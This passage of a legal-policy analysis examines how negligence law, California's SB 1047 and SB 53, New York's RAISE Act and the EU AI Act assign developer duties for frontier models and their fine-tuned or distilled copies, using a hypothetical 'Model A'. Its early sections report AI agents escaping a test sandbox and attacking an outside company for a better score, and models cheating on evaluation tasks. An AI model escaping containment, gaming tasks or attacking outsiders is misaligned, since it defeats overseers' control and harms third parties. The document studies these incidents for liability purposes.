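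In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The incident supports that request, but a rule about deployment would have applied too late, because the agents escaped during testing. Rules for the testing itself would have to cover how developers isolate a model and who monitors it.

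### What a developer should have foreseen

In a negligence case, a court asks what the developer knew or should have known when it acted, not whether the danger was on a set list. A developer can therefore be liable for a danger it never noticed but should have.

*Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), an English case, concerned two men paralyzed after operations in 1947. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into their anesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The court found no negligence, because nobody in the hospital could reasonably have known about the danger at the time. It added that a hospital would be negligent if it made the same mistake after the danger became known.

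A company also has to keep up with its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to follow research and test their products. If other developers had published studies of AI models reacting to false alerts in unison, Model A's developer could hardly call the blackout unforeseeable just because its own staff had not read them. The exact sequence of events would not have to be foreseeable, since courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was.

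The same distinction matters for the Hugging Face incident. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do, but that leaves open whether it should have. The Institute for Law & AI notes that METR had found months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. KQED also describes an earlier test in which a preliminary version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from its sandbox after a researcher dared it to. According to IAPS, media reports suggest that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

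OpenAI could answer that cheating on a task, or escaping when told to, is different from attacking another company without being told to. That answer would be much weaker after July 2026, because any developer that now runs similar tests knows that an agent may attack an outsider to get a better score.

### Does writing down a risk increase liability?

Suppose a tester warns Model A's developer in March that the model gives saboteurs useful advice about dams, and the company releases it unchanged in April. If a dam then collapses, the victims' lawyers could use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. They might also seek punitive damages by arguing that the company consciously ignored it.

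But if the developer responded to the written warning by adding a filter and testing it, the warning would also help prove that the developer had been careful. Under the final SB 1047, good documentation would have counted in the developer's favor. Not writing the warning down would not make the danger unforeseeable, and the tester could still testify about the warning.

Some rules make it less risky for developers to report and fix problems. The California Legislature exempted SB 53's incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, although a plaintiff could still ask a court to make the developer produce its own copy. US courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was negligent, so the developer can fix its filter without worrying that the repair will count against it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting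 under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### A limit to known risks

Reuters wrote in a headline on September 11, 2026 that Senate negotiators might require AI companies to mitigate "known major risks". The article describes a duty of care to prevent "catastrophic risks", without limiting it to known risks. Three days later, Reuters described it as a duty to take reasonable precautions. The senators had published no text, so the word "known" may have come from the headline writer rather than the draft.

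Limiting the duties to known risks would leave out the blackout, and it might leave out the dam until the developer tested for it. Read strictly, the limit would also leave out Model A's possible ability to help attack a power grid, which its testers suspect but have not confirmed. A company could then reduce its duties by testing less. The limit would still have some appeal, because a company can't design a filter for a danger it doesn't know about, and because it would be easier to comply with than a duty to prevent every catastrophe.

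The Senate could avoid this by covering risks a developer "knows or reasonably should know" about, as negligence law does. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft as covering a "foreseeable, imminent" risk. "Foreseeable" would include some dangers the developer had overlooked. But the draft also requires the risk to be imminent and to come from one of three listed sources, so it would not cover the dam.

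Some safeguards work even if nobody has identified the danger. Model A's developer could release the model to a few electricity companies first, watch for unusual behavior and keep the ability to switch it off. These precautions could limit the damage to one region even if nobody had predicted a false weather alert. A duty to mitigate only known risks would give a developer less reason to take them.

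### Models already on the market

The EU's grace period, which ends on August 2, 2027, covers only models that were on the market before the duties began on August 2, 2025. If Model A's developer released an earlier model in the EU in June 2025, it has more than two years to make that model comply. A model released in September 2025 had to comply from the start.

This is reasonable for most older models, which are usually weaker and often withdrawn by their developers within a couple of years. It is less reassuring if users find a new way to make an old model dangerous during the grace period. By then, a developer that published the weights may have no control over the copies.

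SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 and has no general exemption for older models. If the developer had released Model A in November 2025, it would not have needed a transparency report. From January, however, the developer would have had to cover Model A in its framework and report critical safety incidents involving the model. New York's rules will work much the same way from January 1, 2027, and a large developer will also need a disclosure statement to keep operating an older frontier model there.

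SB 1047 would have been harder to apply to older models, because a developer can't take precautions "before beginning to initially train" a model it has already trained. Its ban on making a model available despite an unreasonable risk could still have applied. Negligence law also covers older models, and in some states a manufacturer that learns of a serious danger after selling a product must warn its customers if it can reasonably do so. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product for this purpose, but a developer that runs Model A on its own servers could easily reach the customers who use it.

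## Do the duties follow a fine-tuned or modified model?

If Model A's developer published the weights, somebody else could soon train a copy that no longer refuses to help with attacks. A law can require the developer to guard against this before release, and it can separately place duties on the modifier, the person who changed the model. For small changes, most of these texts leave some responsibility with the first developer and none with the modifier.

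Someone modifying a model can fine-tune its weights, connect it to tools, build it into other software or remove its safeguards. SB 1047 called all of these "post-training modifications". If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and make any of these changes without the original developer's knowledge.

### SB 1047's derivative models

The California Legislature's April 8, 2024 text defined a derivative model as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. The positive safety determination requirement did not apply to derivatives, so a company that fine-tuned an existing model would not have had to make one.

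The burden fell on the first developer instead, which had to allow for other people's changes in both its tests and its safeguards.

Under this arrangement, a model remained a modified copy no matter how much further training it received. Suppose a rival downloaded Model A's weights and trained them further with 2 × 10^27 operations, ten times the original amount. The result might be far more dangerous than Model A, but the rival would have had no determination to make, while Model A's developer would have had to anticipate the rival's work. Under the June 5 text, a model stopped being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations for Model A.

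California Assembly staff then found a loophole in the same definition. It counted a developer's own copies of a model as derivatives, which were exempt from most of the bill's requirements. The staff thought a company could train a model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. On that reading the bill would have covered almost nothing, because a company that sells access to a model runs copies of it on its servers. A court would probably have rejected the argument, since the release conditions applied to the developer of the "nonderivative version", and the company would still have been that developer however many copies it made. The committee's amendments removed the doubt by making developers responsible for both covered models and "covered model derivatives".

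The amendments also replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold is easier to apply, because a modifier may not know how much compute the first developer used. But it becomes stricter as training compute increases. It equals 30 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, 15 percent for Model A, and 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27.

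### How little fine-tuning changes a model

The Assembly staff doubted that a first developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of its original compute. They cited a leaked description of GPT-4, which they did not consider entirely reliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, they noted, OpenAI's fine-tuning guidance suggested that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

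The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. Suppose Model A's developer also used 13 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning takes as much computation per token as the original training. An extra 200,000 tokens would then take about 3 × 10^18 operations and cost about $4 in compute, at the prices that put Model A's training at $280 million. The modifier would have become responsible only at ten million times that much computation.

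A hundred examples might change a model's behavior, such as by teaching it to answer politely or to stop refusing, but they are unlikely to give it a new ability, such as breaking into a control system. This is less reassuring for Model A, because its testers could not rule out that it already has that ability. If it does, a modifier might need to remove only the refusals.

The committee's proposal to let a state office update the thresholds could not have solved the whole problem, because the same threshold determined both who was responsible for a fine-tuned model and how much fine-tuning the original developer had to account for. If the office had lowered the threshold to cover a $4 change, a student with a rented chip would have needed a safety protocol and a shutdown plan. Keeping it high exempted the student but left the original developer to account for every cheap change. The high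 threshold is more sensible, provided that the original developer has to take precautions, not guarantee the outcome.

### What $10 million would have bought

The California Legislature's enrolled text, which the governor vetoed, kept the line of 3 × 10^25 operations and added a cost of $10 million. To see how the two worked together, assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten million dollars then buys 5 million chip-hours:

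5,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

At the same prices, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 20.8 million chip-hours and cost about $42 million. The two lines therefore divide fine-tunes of Model A into three groups.

| Compute spent on fine-tuning Model A | Example | Status of the result, read literally | Is the modifier a "developer"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | $50,000, or 3.6 × 10^22 operations | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | No |
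| More than $10 million, but less than about $42 million | $20 million, or 1.4 × 10^25 operations | Covered model derivative | No |
| About $42 million or more | $60 million, or 4.3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Yes |

The company that spent $60 million would have had all the duties of a developer, including writing a protocol before it began fine-tuning and having a yearly audit. Model A's developer would still have needed a testing procedure that addressed in advance the risk that somebody would use Model A to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

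The company that spent $20 million would have had none of those duties. Model A's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the derivative from causing a critical harm, and could not have released Model A if derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. It would not have needed the ability to shut down copies it did not control.

The middle group depended on the price of compute. If prices fell by a little more than three-quarters, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, and no fine-tune could be both expensive enough and small enough to be a derivative. A fine-tune could also pass the compute line without passing the dollar line, which would make it neither a derivative nor a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute line as prices fell, but the dollar line would have changed only with inflation.

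The text also did not specify whether to add successive fine-tunes together. Three companies could each have spent $20 million fine-tuning the same copy of Model A, one after another. Together they would have used 4.3 × 10^25 operations, but perhaps none would have become a developer.

### Did cheap fine-tunes escape?

The committee's June version treated every fine-tune below the compute line as a derivative. The enrolled text counted one only if it cost more than $10 million, so the bill no longer seems to cover a $50,000 fine-tune. This looks like a drafting mistake. A $10 million floor makes sense for deciding when a modifier takes on a developer's duties, but there is no obvious reason to make the first developer responsible for a $20 million change and not for a cheaper one that is much more likely.

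Read literally, the mistaken wording would also have reopened the loophole for a developer's own copies. Model A's developer could have spent $50,000 fine-tuning it, released the result and claimed that the result was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

A court would have had good reasons to reject that claim. Even after a little extra training, Model A would still have been a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The list of derivatives also included copies combined with other software, so a cheap fine-tune connected to hacking tools might have counted as a derivative on that basis. The developer could have replied that the clause on fine-tuning was more specific and should control.

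The testing duty applied however little a modification cost. The developer's protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, a term that covered changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning and removing safeguards. Model A's developer would therefore have had to consider the $50,000 fine-tune before release even if the result was not legally a derivative.

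The developer could not then have ignored what it found. The release ban applied if Model A itself would "materially enable" a critical harm, and publishing weights that criminals can cheaply turn into an attack tool arguably does that. The gap would have mattered more for later duties, such as reporting an incident that involved a modified copy.

### How well do safeguards survive?

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safeguards do not reliably stay in place after a model is published, which makes the testing duty harder to meet. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models, and that nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

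Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than teaching a model to refuse. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed material about biological threats from a set of training data and trained small models on the rest. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, 1,500 times the Assembly committee's figure. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

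That result does not transfer easily to Model A. The researchers' models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and the subject was biology. Hackers need much of the same knowledge that programmers use to repair systems, so a developer would struggle to filter it out without making the model worse at ordinary work.

A developer can at least test how dangerous a modified copy of its model might be. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High capability level in both areas. OpenAI relied partly on this finding when it decided to publish the weights.

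The final SB 1047 would have required some form of this test. It supports a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, the only claim that helps much once the weights are public. But OpenAI tested with the methods and tools of 2025, and people can keep modifying the published weights for years.

### When a modifier becomes responsible in Europe

The European Commission published guidelines on modified models on July 18, 2025, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes as non-binding. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

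For Model A, a third of the training compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $93 million. That is more than twice the compute threshold in the final SB 1047. Few modifications are that large, as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

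The threshold is much lower for a modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 operations, or about $4.6 million at the same prices. A company planning to spend $20 million on Model A would have a strong reason to find out how much compute the developer used, because knowing the figure would put the company well below the threshold instead of well above it. For models without systemic risk, which do not include Model A, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about $46,000.

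A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider takes on duties that mostly cover only the modification. It would document its own training data, for example, and not the first developer's. But if the model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This is sensible, because nobody can assess the danger of a modification without assessing the model it changed. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the first developer may have to comply too.

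A $50,000 fine-tune falls far below either threshold for Model A. But Slaughter and May call the compute test "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the change was significant. If the fine-tune removed every safeguard from a model that can help attack a power grid, the Commission could argue that it had significantly changed the systemic risk. The modifier would answer that it had no warning from the guidelines, and that a threshold about two thousand times higher should carry weight. I think the modifier would have the stronger argument in an ordinary case, but its argument would be weaker if the whole purpose of the fine-tune was to remove the safeguards.

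The one-third rule does not apply to the first developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If Model A's developer spent $100 million improving it, the result would legally still be Model A. The developer's duties therefore continue through every version.

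The voluntary Code of Practice's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models can also cover a new version of a model that the developer has already assessed. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model to answer questions about electricity bills. If the new version keeps the same safeguards and scores no higher on any test relevant to a given risk, the developer can probably rely on the earlier assessment of that risk.

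A version with its refusals removed could score the same as the original model and still not qualify for the original's safety finding, because the developer knows of a difference that materially increases the risk. The same would be true of an identical copy whose weights the developer planned to publish. A developer can safely apply an earlier finding to another model only if the safeguards that supported the finding are also in place for that model.

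### "Substantially modified" versions in California and New York

California's SB 53, now in force, requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial, so each company largely chooses its own rule. Model A's developer might issue a new report whenever a version passes one of its capability thresholds. It might instead choose a rule based only on compute, and could then remove a safeguard without issuing a new report. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same provision, but its requirement to describe the rule "in detail" might make a careless rule harder to defend.

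SB 53 probably doesn't require the original developer to publish a report when a stranger modifies its model. The duty falls on a developer that is *deploying* the modified version, and a company does not deploy a copy that someone else made and distributed. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, raises the concern that the original developer might also have to report, even though it might not know about the change and the modifier might be anonymous. The post proposes adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties, which would have done no harm but was probably unnecessary.

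The law is less clear about when a company that modifies a model takes on duties of its own. The California Legislature's text counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as cumulative compute. A company that trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has built a frontier model, and can't avoid the law by dividing the training into stages.

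On the newsletter's reading, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10^26 operations themselves, which would cost about $139 million. One reader asked why the original training should not count too. The newsletter's reading is more convincing because the definition of "frontier developer" refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Someone who spent $4 on fine-tuning Model A did not pay for the 2 × 10^26 operations in its original training, but would become a frontier developer if those operations counted.

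New York's law has almost the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine reaches a similar conclusion there about companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. Its list does not include fine-tuning, so it does not settle whether the duties follow a fine-tuned model.

A cheap fine-tune of Model A might still be a frontier model, because its weights come from more than 10^26 operations of training, but its maker would not be a frontier developer. A company could spend $60 million on improving Model A's hacking ability and publish the modified model without a framework or a transparency report. Under the final SB 1047, that company would have had a developer's full duties.

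SB 53 also requires less of the first developer. It does not use the term "post-training modification" and does not expressly require tests of modified copies. Any duty to consider modified copies has to come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes foreseeable harm that a model's deployment will materially contribute to. The term "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", so a developer that publishes weights should consider what people will foreseeably do to them. But the definition excludes cyberattacks that humans direct, even if the attackers have modified the model.

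### Distilled models

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without copying its weights. In distillation, it trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper to run, and its training may use far less compute than the teacher's did.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered some of these student models. The governor signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers replaced it the following March. Under the act, a distilled model was a frontier model if its teacher was a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the operations used for Model A.

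The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. If Model A's developer had spent $6 million on distilling it into a smaller model, Model A Mini, the developer would have needed a protocol, safeguards and a judgement about unreasonable risk before release. A start-up that spent the same amount on distilling Model A would probably have had no duties. The clause therefore mainly stopped large companies from releasing small versions of their own models without precautions.

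The definition also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. A company could have argued that a student trained only in the most dangerous skill, such as attacking networks, was exempt because it could not write contracts or diagnose illnesses as its teacher could. The definition was also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples, so it might not have covered a student that learned from rewards.

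The act had no specific provision for fine-tuned copies. It measured a model's cost by the compute used in its "final training run". If that term meant the fine-tuning run, a $50,000 modification of Model A cost far too little for the copy to count as a frontier model. If it meant the main training run, as opposed to earlier experiments, the copy was still a frontier model. Under either reading, the person who spent the $50,000 was not a large developer.

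Neither the New York State Senate's amended text of 2026 nor SB 53 has a distillation clause. Model A Mini, trained with 4.3 × 10^24 operations, would fall far below the threshold of 10^26 in both states. The developer could argue that it had trained a new, small model and had not modified Model A. If that argument succeeded, it could release Mini without a transparency report, even if Mini kept most of Model A's ability to attack a network. If the developer had made Mini by cutting down Model A's weights, the attorney general might answer that Mini was a material modification of Model A. That answer would be much weaker if the developer had trained Mini from scratch on Model A's outputs alone.

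In Europe, Mini's own training run would also be below the threshold of 10^25 operations, so Mini would not be presumed to have systemic risk if only that run counted. The Commission could still classify it as a model with systemic risk because of its capabilities, which makes the European rule better suited to distillation than a compute threshold alone.

### Can a developer answer for strangers?

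The California Chamber of Commerce objected in 2024 that SB 1047 could make developers liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", which would discourage them from releasing open models. It thought responsibility should rest with the user who intended harm. The objection is natural for a developer that publishes weights, because it cannot see who downloads them, inspect what those users do or shut down their copies.

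The part of the Chamber's complaint about the shutdown duty was right. The Assembly committee accepted the point and limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controls. The committee's staff assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The rest of the complaint, that a developer cannot control its model after publication, is weaker, because the developer chose to publish and had full control until then. Before publishing, it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, test what the result can do, and keep the weights private if the result is alarming. A duty to do this does not require the developer to control anyone else. The final version of SB 1047 would also have stopped developers from using license terms to escape the duty, by voiding any contract that shifted liability for a violation to users in return for access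 to a model.

Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols. Baker McKenzie describes this as a legal defense.

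Suppose criminals download Model A, remove its refusals and use it to plan an attack. The developer is probably a substantial factor if the criminals could not have done this without the model. It could foresee that somebody would remove the refusals, and it could have prevented this by keeping the weights private. It might still argue that an attack was possible but not "probable". That argument would be reasonable if its tests had been inconclusive, but weak if its own fine-tuned copy had shut down a replica power grid.

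The amended act dropped this clause, along with the ban and the safeguards duty, which were the main reasons the clause mattered. A large developer may still assert that another person was responsible for the harm.

Open-weight developers have a better argument, which is that the public would lose the benefits of open models. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study the weights directly. If the law required safeguards that nobody could remove by modifying the model, no developer could lawfully publish a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to build such safeguards. I think that is the right result for a model that has proved dangerous. It would be the wrong result for a weak model, and the gpt-oss tests suggest that a developer can tell the two apart at least some of the time. Model A is neither weak nor proven dangerous,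 so its developer should try hard to make a dangerous modified copy before deciding whether to release the weights.

### A $50,000 fine-tune of Model A

Suppose the developer publishes Model A's weights. A small company spends $50,000 to remove the model's refusals and train its copy on examples of attacks on industrial control systems, then posts the new weights online.

| Text and status | What the first developer had to do, or must do, about later changes | When a modifier of Model A takes on a developer's duties |
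|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of April 8, 2024 (bill, later amended) | Test for expert fine-tuning; put safeguards in place against harm from derivatives | At no amount of fine-tuning |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Test for any post-training modification; take reasonable care over derivatives | At 3 × 10^25 operations, about $42 million |
| RAISE Act, text of June 2025 (signed, later replaced) | Describe tests for whether people could modify the model dangerously | Only if it has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on such training |
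| SB 53 (in force) and amended RAISE Act (effective January 1, 2027) | No express duty to test modified copies | Probably above 10^26 operations of its own, about $139 million |
| EU AI Act (in force), with the Commission's guidelines (non-binding) and the Code (voluntary) | Under the Code, use safeguards that withstand fine-tuning | Above 6.7 × 10^25 operations, about $93 million, or after a smaller change that is still significant |

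The small company is below every compute threshold. Of the rules in force in late 2026, only the European test of significance might make it responsible, and the Commission would have to depart from its own indicative figure to apply that test. Under older law, anyone the attack injured could still sue the company for negligence, and it could face criminal charges if it meant to help hackers.

Model A's developer would be in a worse position in Europe than in California. If it had signed the Code, it would have promised to use safeguards that resist removal, and if a $50,000 fine-tune defeated them, that would be evidence that it had misjudged the risk. In California, it would only have to show that it had followed its own framework, which might not cover fine-tuning by outsiders.

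The developer could have avoided most of this by letting customers fine-tune Model A only on its own servers, where it could have noticed the examples of attacks and refused the job.
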